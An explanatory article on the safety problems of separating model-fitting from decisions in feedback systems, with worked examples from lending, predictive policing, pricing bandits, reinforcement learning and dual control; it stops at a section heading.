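# Separating learning from decision-making in systems that learn from feedback, and the safety problems it creates

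## What it means to separate learning from decision-making

Many computer systems that act on the world have two parts. A learner fits a model to data, and a decision rule turns the model's output into an action, such as approving a loan, sending a patrol to a particular area or showing an article. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning call the decision rule a policy. Organisations often build the two parts separately. Statisticians fit the model as if the system's actions did not affect the data, and other people decide how to use its output. In some settings this arrangement is provably the best one. In others, the actions affect the data used to fit the next model, so the assumptions behind the fitting no longer hold.

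In a separated system, the learner does not account for how people will use its output or how the resulting actions will affect later data. A joined system chooses actions based partly on what information they will yield and how they will change later data.

### The parts of a lending system

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes automated decisions as a chain of parts. Consumer lending fits this description. When a person applies for a loan, nobody can directly measure their ability to repay, so the lender records features that stand in for it, such as a credit score. The learner's model uses these features to estimate the probability of repayment, and the decision rule approves the loan if the estimate is above a threshold. Months later, the borrower repays or defaults. The lender adds the features and the outcome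 to its dataset and fits the model again (retraining).

Pagan and colleagues borrow two terms from dynamical systems theory. In an open-loop system, signals run one way, from applicant to decision. In a closed-loop system, the decision returns as an input to some earlier part of the chain, forming a feedback loop. Retraining alone does not close the loop. If the lender could find out how every applicant would have repaid, including those it refused, its dataset would grow each month but its decisions would not affect the data. A feedback loop is also not a fault in itself. Biswas, She and Kang (2023) point out in *Towards Safe ML-Based Systems in Presence of Feedback Loops* that control engineers build loops on purpose to hold a system's output at a desired level.

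The lender's learner does supervised learning: it fits a model to examples whose outcomes are already known. The standard guarantees for this method assume that these examples and future cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are all drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the process to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one trial shot. A poor archer may get lucky, and the chance that at least one does grows with the number of poor archers who try out. Statistical theory bounds that risk, but the bounds don't account for a competition that changes because of who was sent to it. Seldin's chapter on the pitfalls of this kind of learning opens with the i.i.d. assumption.

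Reinforcement learning drops the assumption. The learner generates its own examples by acting and receiving rewards or penalties. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that such data cannot be i.i.d. because each action influences both the later states of the environment and the data that follow. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), this dependency can cause cycles in learning or leave the algorithm at a local maximum, a solution that no small change improves although better ones exist. It also creates a need for exploration, which means choosing an action partly for the information it will yield. For example, a lender that explored would approve some loans it expected to lose money on, to find out whether people it normally refuses would repay. However, a system that learns by acting is not necessarily joined, because it can gather all its data through its own actions and still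 choose each action as if it had nothing left to learn.

### When separation costs nothing

Separation is harmless when three conditions hold together:

- The actions do not affect which data arrive.
- The actions do not change the quantity the model predicts.
- The learner weights its errors as the decision weights them.

A farmer who irrigates according to a rain forecast meets the conditions about data and about the predicted quantity without trying, but a lender can easily break both. The weather service records the rain whether or not the farmer irrigates, and irrigating one field doesn't affect whether it rains.

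The condition about errors is less obvious, but an example shows why it matters. Suppose the lender earns 10 on each repaid loan and loses 60 on each default, so that lending breaks even at a repayment probability of 60/70, or about 0.86. Suppose also that applicants fall into three groups of equal size, whose true repayment probabilities are 0.95, 0.84 and 0.40. Model A estimates 0.95, 0.88 and 0.40, and model B estimates 0.92, 0.80 and 0.55. A learner that minimises squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, picks model A, because its squared errors add up to 0.0016, against 0.025 for model B. But model A's one error puts the middle group above the break-even point, so a lender using it approves that group and loses an average of 1.2 per loan there. For every three applicants, one from each group, this lender earns 5.3 on average. A lender using model B earns 6.5, because model B's estimates,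 though wrong for every group, lead the lender to approve only the best one.

One remedy is to choose the model parameters that would have produced the best decisions on past data. In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) compared this integrated method with estimating first and optimising afterwards. They measured regret, the shortfall of a decision against the best possible one. The integrated method does better when the family of candidate models does not contain the true one, as the lending example would suggest. When the family does contain the true model and data are plentiful, estimating first does better, in the sense that its regret is no more likely than the integrated method's to exceed any given size. This is because regret near the optimum grows roughly with the square of the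 errors in the parameters, and maximum likelihood, the standard way of estimating first, makes those errors as small as any method can in large samples.

So the condition about errors matters only to the extent that the model is wrong in ways that more data won't fix. Most models of human behaviour probably have large errors of this kind. The comparison also assumes i.i.d. data, so it doesn't cover cases where decisions influence the data.

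### A case where separation is provably optimal

Control engineering has an exact theorem on this subject for the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem. In this problem, a system has a hidden state, such as the position and velocity of a boat, that changes according to known linear equations with random Gaussian disturbances. Sensors measure a linear function of the state, with Gaussian noise. The controller must keep down a penalty that grows with the square of the deviations from target and the square of the control effort.

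An engineer can split this problem in two. The Kalman filter, a recursive procedure, combines all the measurements so far into the best estimate of the state, x̂. A separate calculation finds the gain K, the matrix that would convert the state into the best command if sensors revealed the state perfectly. The separation theorem allows the engineer to put the two results together unchanged:

u(t) = −K(t) x̂(t)

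No other way of choosing the command u from the measurements has a lower expected cost. Acting on the current best estimate as if it were the truth is called certainty equivalence.

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, cautions that substituting an estimate for the true state needs a proof, because an estimate that minimises estimation error need not minimise the cost of control. His proof first rewrites the expected cost as a fixed amount plus a penalty on the gap between the command given and the command that perfect knowledge of the state would call for. The controller cannot close that gap completely because it doesn't know the state, but it can cancel the predictable part, and the formula does this. The rest of the penalty is due to estimation error.

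In LQG, the commands cannot alter that error. A command moves the true state by a known amount, and the filter moves the estimate by the same amount, so the difference between the two stays the same. If a navigator knows a boat's position to within 10 metres and the engine moves the boat exactly 50 metres, the navigator still knows its position to within 10 metres. No command gives better information than any other, so there is no reason to explore. Control theorists say that such a system has no dual effect, meaning that commands steer the system but don't change how accurately its state can be estimated.

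Even in this favourable setting, the argument is easy to get wrong. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) criticises early treatments for overlooking that a nonlinear control law makes the signals in the loop non-Gaussian. In 1974, Bar-Shalom and Tse published an influential theorem linking certainty equivalence to the absence of a dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel gave a counterexample to it in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (2022).

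The result can fail when just one assumption changes. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, kept the linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic cost, but let the sensor's sensitivity depend on the control input. In one example, the sensor registers the state only while the controller applies some input, and the initial estimate of the state is zero. A state of zero requires no input, so the separated controller applies none. The sensor then returns only noise, the estimate stays at zero, and the controller continues to apply no input while the true state drifts.

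In some less extreme settings, they prove that the standard LQG command is a local maximum of the cost, so any small departure from it would be an improvement. The damage depends on how close that command is to the one that blinds the sensor. In their numerical experiments, the LQG command remained optimal when the two were far apart. Their safeguard is to have enough of the sensor's output be independent of the command, which keeps the estimation error bounded whatever the controller does. A later paper on the same class of systems, *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026), concludes that separated design "is not generally reliable" for them, and notes that other linear policies can achieve a lower cost by keeping the state observable.

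The dynamics were fully known in these examples, so the failure comes from sensing alone. Unknown dynamics couple estimation and control in another way, which engineers study as dual control.

### Why organisations separate anyway

Separating estimation from control is convenient, and Sattar and colleagues observe that practitioners commonly do it even without a guarantee that it is optimal. Hardt and Recht judge in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that fitting a model and then acting as if it were true is optimal or near optimal "in a surprising number of scenarios".

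Separation is convenient largely because each part can be tested on its own. Lee shows that in the time-invariant version of LQG, an engineer can check the stability of the controller and the estimator separately, and if both are stable, so is the combination (leaving noise aside). A lender can likewise test its model on past loans that it didn't use to fit the model, and have a different team review the threshold. Separation also makes the parts easier to reuse. An engineer who replaces a sensor recalculates the filter but keeps the control gain. A lender can use one estimate of repayment probability for approvals, interest rates and credit limits.

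The separation can also be a division of labour between people and models. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe current AI development as an assembly line on which engineers and data scientists collect and curate data and train successive components of a model. They write that deployed models "learn essentially *nothing*". They regard this outsourcing of learning to human experts as a defect and propose systems that would learn from their own activity. Their criticism omits one merit of the assembly line, which is that people can inspect the data from a system's experience before training the next version on it.

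Testing modules separately can still miss the effects of a feedback loop. Biswas and colleagues argue that most software testing methods examine a system as it is, whereas these effects build up gradually and may become evident only after long use. For example, a lender's model can pass its accuracy test and its threshold can pass review on launch day, but neither check covers how the system will behave after three years of retraining on the lender's own approvals.

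### Where the decision feeds back

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback loops in automated decisions and sorted the loops into five types, based on which part of the chain the decision alters. All five can occur in lending. The last column of the table shows how each type relates to the conditions under which separation is harmless.

| Loop | What the decision alters | In lending | Condition at risk |
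|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system | People from groups with many refusals stop applying | Which data arrive |
| Individual | A person's real characteristics | A loan changes the borrower's actual capacity to repay | What the model predicts |
| Feature | A person's measured characteristics | Repayment raises the credit score, default lowers it | What the model predicts, if the score's meaning shifts |
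| ML model | The data for training or validation | The lender records repayment only for people it lent to | Which data arrive |
| Outcome | The result itself | A high-risk rating brings a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier | What the model predicts |

Individual and feature loops are easy to confuse. Spending a loan on training for a better job changes the borrower, while opening several credit lines to raise a credit score changes only the measurement. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people respond strategically to the decision rule, as in the credit-line example. They acknowledge that in much of the literature it is hard to tell whether the modellers meant a change in the person or in the measurement. Several loops can also run at once. Some loops change the outcomes a model predicts, which a separate line of research studies as performative prediction.

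Different types of loop have different consequences, some of them benign. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. With a sampling loop, in which users who received no recommendation left the platform, one group shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps. With a feature loop, a built-in underestimate of one group's interests disappeared because each new observation corrected the estimate. The sizes of these effects depend on rules the researchers chose, such as replacing departed users in proportion to the groups still present, but the finding that a loop can either create or remove a bias does not depend on the exact numbers.

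None of the five types corresponds to the condition about errors. A lender can lose money because its system weights errors badly, even if the system has no feedback, and repairing feedback loops would not help. The conditions can fail separately, so there is no reason to expect one fix for all of them. For each condition, the questions are what goes wrong when it fails, and whether joining learning to decision-making solves the problem or gives the system a reason to tamper with the data it learns from.

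## Decisions that determine which data the learner sees

A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. This breaks the first of the three conditions under which separation is harmless, because the lender's decisions determine which outcomes enter its dataset. If the refusal was a mistake, the later data won't show it, and the next model will probably repeat it because it is fitted to the loans the lender approved.

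### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave this problem its name. A label is the recorded outcome that a learner treats as the right answer. One of the paper's examples is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have missed a hearing only if a judge releases the defendant. Medical statisticians had encountered the same problem, known as verification bias, decades earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work from 1983 on diagnostic tests, whose measured accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients also get the definitive test for the illness.

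*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the problem in terms of probabilities. The lender wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that an applicant with features X repays, but its data only let it estimate P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that the lender approved the loan. If approval depends on X alone, the two probabilities are equal for every kind of applicant the lender sometimes approves, and it lacks data only on the kinds it always refuses. Human decision-makers rarely rely on X alone. Suppose 100 people with short credit histories apply, and a loan officer approves the 30 who made a good impression in conversation, which nobody records. If 27 of the 30 repay, the learner estimates a repayment rate of 90 per cent for people with short histories. If only 42 of the other 70 would have repaid, the true rate is 69 per cent.

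A lender that relied on that overestimate would approve everyone with a short history, see about 31 defaults in every hundred loans, and lower the estimate. If the lender instead underestimates repayment, it refuses applicants and gets no repayment data from them. Retraining therefore tends to correct overestimates but preserve underestimates.

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) uses "censoring" for cases where a system refuses a group in every round and so never observes its outcomes. In one simulation, the first training set contained no good repayers from a group that made up 15 per cent of applicants. The system refused everyone in that group for its entire lifetime, despite repeated retraining. Its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter, was 0.811 on the data it had collected,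 slightly better than the 0.795 of a system that had started with representative data. On an unbiased sample of all applicants, its AUC was 0.660, against 0.756 for the other system. In another simulation, a single tightening of the approval rule at the start permanently excluded a group, and the AUC on the collected data again did not reveal the exclusion.

The same gap distorts tests of a model on past decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reviews research that found that evaluating credit models on approved applicants misstates both accuracy and fairness for the full applicant pool. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) attributes the problem to test data that come from the same decision system people hope to improve.

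### How a greedy learner abandons the better option

A greedy learner always takes the action it currently estimates to be best, which is certainty equivalence applied to a choice among options. A small example shows exactly how often this goes wrong.

In each round, a system chooses between a familiar option, which it knows to succeed half the time, and a new option, which in truth succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The system starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for the new option. After s successes and f failures, its estimate of the new option's success rate is

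(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

This is at least one half exactly when the number of successes, s, is at least the number of failures, f. If ties go to the new option, the learner keeps choosing it until failures first exceed successes. It then switches to the familiar option, which gives it no data about the new one, so it never switches back.

Let h be the probability that failures ever get one ahead of successes. With probability 0.4, the first trial fails and this happens at once. With probability 0.6, the first trial succeeds, and failures must then make up one place twice over, which has probability h². Therefore

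h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

The solutions are 1 and 0.4/0.6. The smaller one applies because successes tend to outnumber failures over time, which gives the learner some chance of never abandoning the new option. A greedy learner therefore abandons the better option for good with probability two thirds.

A learner that gives up usually does so early. The chance that it has given up is 40 per cent after one trial and nearly 50 per cent within three, and the learners that give up do so after five trials on average. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected loss is about 66 successes. The prior is unbiased and the updating is correct, so the loss comes from the learner treating its estimate as settled when the estimate is least reliable.

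A larger starting dataset does not reliably solve this. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proved the first general results on the failure of greedy learning in bandit problems, the standard mathematical model of repeated choice among options with unknown rewards. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) summarises these results as showing that the learner still gets stuck with substantial probability when it starts with many samples of each option.

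A more optimistic prior helps more. If the system credits the new option with nine imaginary successes, it abandons the option only when real failures outnumber real successes by ten, which happens with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent. The expected loss over 1,000 rounds falls below two successes. But the system also takes longer to reject bad options. If the new option succeeded only 40 per cent of the time, the optimistic learner would try it 50 times on average before giving up, compared with five times for the original learner.

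*The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) analyses this trade-off for any number of options. A stronger prior makes the greedy rule exponentially less likely to settle permanently on a worse option, but it increases early losses. In the paper's numerical experiments, greedy rules with a well-chosen prior matched or beat leading exploration methods over limited periods, so deliberate exploration is not always worth the losses it causes in a short campaign or trial. The greedy rule's expected loss still grows in proportion to time in the long run, which makes the result less reassuring for a lender that expects to retrain for decades.

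### Sellers that stop learning too soon

Economists studied the same failure long before lenders used machine learning. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a seller who learns about demand by setting prices and who values future profit less than present profit. Keskin and Zeevi (2017) recount in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* that even the optimal policy for such a seller may never identify the best price, an outcome Rothschild called incomplete learning. This outcome need not be a mistake, since another experiment may cost more than the seller expects to gain from it.

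Certainty equivalence is harder to justify. In 1976, simulations by Anderson and Taylor suggested that repeatedly fitting a model by least squares and acting on the fit would eventually find the truth. In 1982, Lai and Robbins gave a counterexample in which the actions converge to the edge of the permitted range. Keskin and Zeevi showed that a policy that "estimates as if there is no optimization" can also settle at a point inside the range where its actions yield no information about what it has got wrong.

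*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives a pricing example of such a point. A seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. The chance of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second, so both give a chance of one half at a price of 1. A seller who gives the second curve a probability of two thirds, and who maximises expected revenue from the next customer, will charge exactly 1. Each customer is then equally likely to buy under either curve, so no number of customers changes the seller's belief. The best price is about 0.78 if the first curve is correct and 1.33 if the second is, so the seller loses 8 or 6 per cent of the attainable revenue, respectively, on every customer, indefinitely.

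Small changes to the short-sighted rule fix the problem in this model. Harrison and colleagues proved that a policy learns exponentially fast which of the two curves is true if it always picks prices at which the curves differ by some minimum amount. Two modified versions of the rule keep the total expected loss below a constant, however many customers arrive.

Keskin and Zeevi found that a changing market can dislodge a stuck seller on its own only if the unknown quantity drifts away from the uninformative point faster than a critical rate. Fluctuations are not enough. They also found that a learner can escape without deliberate experiments by limiting how much old data it uses.

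### An urn model of predictive policing

When a learner decides where police patrol, its output can also raise the recorded crime count in the places it selects. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. A precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn holds balls of one colour for each area, in proportion to the area's past recorded crime. Each day, the police draw a ball, put it back and send the officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the police add another ball of that colour.

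Suppose a day's patrol discovers a crime with probability 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B. If A's share of the balls is x, the probabilities of adding a ball on a given day are

- for A: 0.6x
- for B: 0.5(1 − x)

The odds that a new ball belongs to A are therefore 1.2 times A's current odds in the urn. At an even split, 54.5 per cent of new balls go to A. Once A holds 54.5 per cent, 59 per cent of new balls go to A, and so on. A's share can settle only at 0 or 1, and Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of the area with the higher rate tends to 1, even if the rates are as close as 11 and 10 per cent. If the rates are exactly equal, the share settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls, so the system never learns that the rates are equal.

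The theorem describes a limit, and A's share can approach it slowly. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, A's share is only about 68 per cent when A has 10,000 balls. Real systems forget old incidents, which keeps the urn small, so each new discovery shifts the share more.

Whether this result is a failure depends on the goal. An officer who wanted only to discover as many crimes as possible should go to A every day. Ensign and colleagues set the goal of patrolling each area in proportion to its share of crime, by which A should get 0.6/1.1, or about 54.5 per cent, of patrols. The records also become misleading for any other purpose, because they make B appear to have almost no crime.

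In the corrected update, the police draw a second ball after discovering a crime and record the crime only if the second ball's colour differs from the first. The probability of adding a ball for A becomes 0.6x(1 − x), and for B it becomes 0.5(1 − x)x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so new balls arrive in the ratio 0.6 to 0.5 whatever the current share, and A's share tends to 54.5 per cent. In effect, the police discard records from an area in proportion to how often they patrol it. The table shows the calculation for 100 days on which A has 90 per cent of the patrols.

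| | Area A | Area B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol days | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Crimes discovered | 54 | 5 | 91.5% |
| Records kept after the second draw | 5.4 | 4.5 | 54.5% |
| Discoveries divided by patrol probability | 60 | 50 | 54.5% |

The last row reaches the same share without throwing records away, by a method that survey statisticians call Horvitz–Thompson estimation.

Ensign and colleagues tested both updates in simulations based on Oakland, California, using earlier researchers' crime records and estimates of drug use. The records held 609 incidents for the most heavily recorded area and only 7 for a randomly chosen one. Estimated drug use differed far less, at 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.36 in the second. The target was to allocate patrols in proportion to these rates, which would send them to the first area 61.0 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 simulated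 days, every patrol eventually went to the first area with the ordinary urn, while the corrected urn produced a share near the target. They also applied the correction to an implementation of PredPol, a commercial system that models crimes as triggering further crimes nearby. PredPol's allocations varied greatly between runs without the correction. With it, they stayed around the target but still fluctuated considerably. The correction only filters the incoming data, so a police force could use it without access to the software's internals.

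Crimes that residents report reduce the runaway feedback, because they enter the records whether or not an officer is present. If residents report crime at the true rates, and reported and discovered crimes carry equal weight, the uncorrected urn in the 0.6 and 0.5 example settles at 56.8 per cent for A, close to the correct share. If reports carry only a tenth of the weight, it settles at 71.3 per cent. But if residents of B reported only half the crimes they saw while residents of A reported all of them, reports alone would put A's share at 70.6 per cent, and a filter on discovered crime would not correct this.

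The model also assumes that patrols do not deter crime. If they did, the predictions would change the crime rates they are meant to predict. The model has two areas, one type of crime and officers who discover crime at its true rate. The simulations show that the mechanism can dominate under those assumptions, but they do not measure how much it has distorted policing in any real city.

### Learning from another agent's experience

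When a decision rule leaves its learner without enough data, supplying data from a better decision rule may not solve the problem. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) found that this remedy can fail even when the data are demonstrably sufficient. They trained pairs of neural networks on Atari video games. The active network played and learned from its own play. The passive network had the same design and received the same batches of data in the same order, but it never played during training. The passive networks generally did much worse, a result the researchers named the tandem effect.

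To find the cause, they gave the passive network the active network's own learning targets, which closed only a small part of the gap. In a harsher test, they copied a trained network, froze one copy and kept training the other on the frozen copy's play. The second copy started with a good policy, yet its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. The best explanation is that a good player rarely makes bad moves, so its data contain few examples of them. A flexible network can extrapolate wrongly and overrate a move that the data hardly cover. An active learner would try the move, lose points and correct the estimate, but a passive learner can't. This is the same asymmetry the lender faced, since acting on an overestimate exposes it.

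The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the training data came from the learner's own play, and disappeared when half did. Greater randomness in the active network's play also helped. These results come from 2021 game-playing networks, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical copies of a small open-weight model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a two-turn button game. One copy's rewards depended on its answers. The other copy was yoked: it received the first copy's rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new task. In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers improved faster, by an average of 4.02 percentage points of expected net reward.

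Those copies had also practised different answers, so Schulz ran a second experiment in which both copies trained on identical answers written in advance and received equal numbers of rewards. Again, the copies whose rewards depended on the answers learned a later task faster, by 8.67 points across 16 pairs. Neither copy chose its own data, so "control" here means that rewards carry information about the answers. Schulz also measured the speed of later learning, whereas the Atari study measured success at the original task. In the first experiment, yoked copies learned about as fast as copies that had received no reward training, so the difference was mostly a benefit of informative rewards. These results come from small models and toy games, but they suggest that breaking the link between actions and feedback removes a benefit to later learning that current test scores may not show.

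### Randomised actions and reweighted data

The simplest way to keep data coming from every option is to choose at random some of the time. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the system picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action that looks best. With two options and ε at 5 per cent, the abandoned option from the earlier example would still get about 25 trials in every 1,000 rounds. However, the system keeps choosing the worse option some of the time, long after it is clear which is better.

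Other methods explore less as they learn more. Upper-confidence-bound methods choose the option whose success rate could plausibly be highest, which favours options that have been tried less often. Thompson sampling draws one success rate at random from the system's current beliefs about each option and picks the option with the highest draw. In the example, the greedy learner never tries the new option again after a single failure, whereas Thompson sampling would try it in the next round with probability 25 per cent. After three failures and no successes, that probability would be 6.25 per cent. It never reaches zero, so a run of failures cannot permanently stop the system from trying the option. For such methods, the expected total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

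Randomising also makes past data usable for questions about other decision rules, provided that the system logs the probability of each action it took. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications. It approves all 800 applicants with long credit histories, and 720 repay. It approves each of the 200 applicants with short histories with probability 0.1, so that 20 get loans, and 14 repay. Among approved applicants, the repayment rate is 734/820, or 89.5 per cent. Inverse-propensity weighting divides each outcome by the probability that the system would observe it:

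(720/1 + 14/0.1) / 1,000 = 0.86

This is the right answer for the whole pool if the 20 are typical, because each of them represents ten people. The method is the same as dividing discovered crimes by the patrol probability.

The weights also magnify the effect of chance. If 12 of the 20 had repaid instead of 14, the estimate would have fallen by two percentage points, and luck alone produces differences of that size. If the approval probability were zero, there would be no outcomes to weight, so weighting has to be used alongside exploration. Weighting also requires the true approval probabilities, which a lender knows if its own software made the random choice but usually doesn't know if a loan officer made the decision.

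### Who bears the cost of exploration

In those calculations, the lender's 20 exploratory loans cost it only 220 in total, at a gain of 10 per repayment and a loss of 60 per default. But six borrowers have defaulted, and they may carry damaged credit records for years. Chien and colleagues point out that people whom a system approves at random can be harmed by bad credit, insecure jobs or unnecessary medical tests. With bail, a mistaken release may harm someone who had no part in the decision. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) observe in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* that exploration burdens the current user while its benefits go mainly to future users.

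Refusing to explore also burdens people, though less visibly. Chien and colleagues cite estimates that some 26 million Americans cannot get credit without a credit history or build a history without credit. A lender that never explores doesn't learn which of them would repay, and they go without credit. Exploration is easiest to defend when the action is reversible, the possible harm is small and the person could benefit. A small loan to an applicant just below the threshold comes closer to meeting these conditions than releasing a defendant by lottery does.

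Chien and colleagues study recourse, an alternative that relies less on chance. The lender tells refused applicants what they could change to gain approval. Those who make the change receive loans, so the lender can see whether they repay. This works best when the change makes repayment more likely. If it only raises a score, applicants learn to game the model and the new data are misleading. When nobody knows which features affect repayment, Chien and colleagues propose combining recourse with randomisation.

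Volunteers can also do the exploring. Banihashem and colleagues modelled customers who choose between two products after reading all earlier reviews. When every customer picked the product with the better average, the group could settle on the worse one. A small fraction of sufficiently optimistic customers, who gave the less-tried product the benefit of the doubt, greatly reduced the loss for everyone. These customers choose to take the risk, whereas a loan applicant in a random trial may not know about it.

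### When varied cases make exploration unnecessary

A greedy system sometimes gets the data it needs without deliberately exploring. Slivkins and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens for problems with a finite set of possible reward patterns. A greedy learner can get stuck when there is a decoy, a false account of the rewards that makes a worse option look best but is right about how that option performs. In the earlier example, a world in which the new option succeeds 40 per cent of the time and the familiar option succeeds half the time is a decoy. The familiar option looks better in that world, and it really does succeed half the time, so nothing the learner sees after choosing it contradicts the decoy. If the system were designed with the information that the two success rates add up to 1.1, the decoy would be ruled out, because seeing the familiar option succeed half the time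 would imply 60 per cent for the new one.

Variety among cases can rule out decoys in a similar way. Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding up the effects of income and length of credit history. It refuses most people with short histories but approves those with high incomes. The model can learn the effect of a short history from their repayments and apply it to people with lower incomes whom the lender has always refused. Slivkins and colleagues show that greedy learning succeeds in linear problems of this kind if the cases are diverse enough. When they assumed only that similar cases have similar outcomes, greedy learning failed in almost all instances. The lender therefore relies on its formula being right for people whose repayments it has never observed, and it cannot check that with its own data.

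Differences between decision-makers provide a less demanding source of evidence. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) starts from the fact that a lenient loan officer may approve an applicant whom a strict one would refuse. If applicants are assigned to officers roughly at random, the lenient officers' approvals show how some of the strict officers' refusals would have turned out. An institution that replaces its officers with a single model to make decisions more consistent loses this evidence.

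## Controllers that estimate a system while steering it

Unlike a lender that refuses applicants, a controller gets a new measurement at every step, whatever it does. The separation theorem assumes that the engineer already knows how the system responds to commands. If the controller has to estimate those responses while it steers, its commands affect how much it can learn from the measurements. The measurements can then lack the information it needs, most easily when control is going well.

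### How steady control hides the system

Suppose that a system's deviation from its target, x, changes according to

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t)

Here u is the command, a is the factor by which the deviation would grow or shrink without control, and b is the strength of the command's effect. The true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1, so an uncontrolled deviation grows by 20 per cent per step. The controller applies u = −kx, with a gain k of 1. Substituting this into the equation gives

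x(t+1) = (a − bk) x(t) = 0.2 x(t)

This controller works well, since it removes 80 per cent of any deviation at each step. But its data determine only the factor 0.2. Every model in which a − b equals 0.2 fits equally well, and more data would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise. Now suppose an engineer picks one of these models and redesigns the controller by setting k to a/b, so that any deviation would vanish in one step if the model were right.

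| Fitted a | Fitted b | Recommended gain | True factor with that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 (true) | 1 (true) | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | −1.8 |

With the last model, the controller overshoots at every step, and a deviation of 0.01 exceeds 1 after eight steps. The true system is stable only for gains between 0.2 and 2.2. Overestimating b does little harm here, but a large underestimate makes the commands far too strong.

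Control engineers call this a problem of closed-loop identifiability, meaning whether data gathered under feedback are enough to determine the parameters. Using two different gains would solve it in this example. Data from the old gain show that a − b = 0.2, data from the new one show that a − 3b = −1.8, and the only solution is the true pair, a = 1.2 and b = 1. The bad controller's failure therefore reveals the true values within one step, but in an aircraft that failure may cause a crash.

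A safer remedy is to add a small random probe to each command and measure how the next deviation responds. If outside disturbances have a standard deviation of 1 and the probe has one of 0.1, the standard error of the estimate of b falls to 0.1 after about 10,000 steps. The probe adds 1 per cent to the variance of the deviation. A probe five times as strong gives the same accuracy in 400 steps but adds 25 per cent. The total extra variance over all the steps is the same in both cases.

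### Actions that both steer and probe

In 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum gave this conflict a general form, which he called dual control. Each command is meant both to steer the system as well as current knowledge allows and to produce information that will improve later steering.

In principle, dynamic programming finds the best balance. Let π be the controller's belief, a probability distribution over the current state and the unknown parameters. The lowest expected total cost from time t onwards is

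V_t(π) = min over u of { E[cost(x, u)] + E[V_{t+1}(π′)] }

Here π′ is the belief after the next measurement, updated by Bayes' rule. The calculation starts at the final step and works backwards. The command affects the second term by changing both the system's future state and how much uncertainty remains about the system. Certainty equivalence replaces π with a single best estimate, which removes the value of information from the calculation.

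A boat whose steering may be connected backwards shows the difference. The boat is 1 metre off course, and each unit of command moves it 1 metre left or right, depending on the connection. Both connections are equally likely. The penalty at each step is the square of the distance off course, plus a negligible amount for effort. The average effect of a command is zero, so a certainty-equivalent controller does nothing and accumulates a penalty of 10 over ten steps. A controller that accounts for its uncertainty but looks only one step ahead also does nothing, because any command raises the expected penalty at the next step. A dual controller nudges the boat by 0.1 metres. This leaves the boat 0.9 or 1.1 metres off course, with an average penalty of 1.01, and shows which way the steering is connected, so the controller can then return the boat to its course at once. With noisy sensors, the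 nudge would have to be larger.

This problem is easy to solve because a single probability describes the belief. In the earlier example with unknown a and b and Gaussian noise, the belief takes six numbers: the deviation, two estimates, two variances and a covariance. A grid with 100 values for each would have a trillion points, and at every time step the program would have to compare commands and average over possible measurements at each point. A system with four state variables and two inputs can have 24 unknown parameters, and describing the state and a general Gaussian belief about those parameters takes 328 numbers. Engineers therefore usually use approximations, such as certainty equivalence with some added probing.

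### Persistent excitation, drift and bursting

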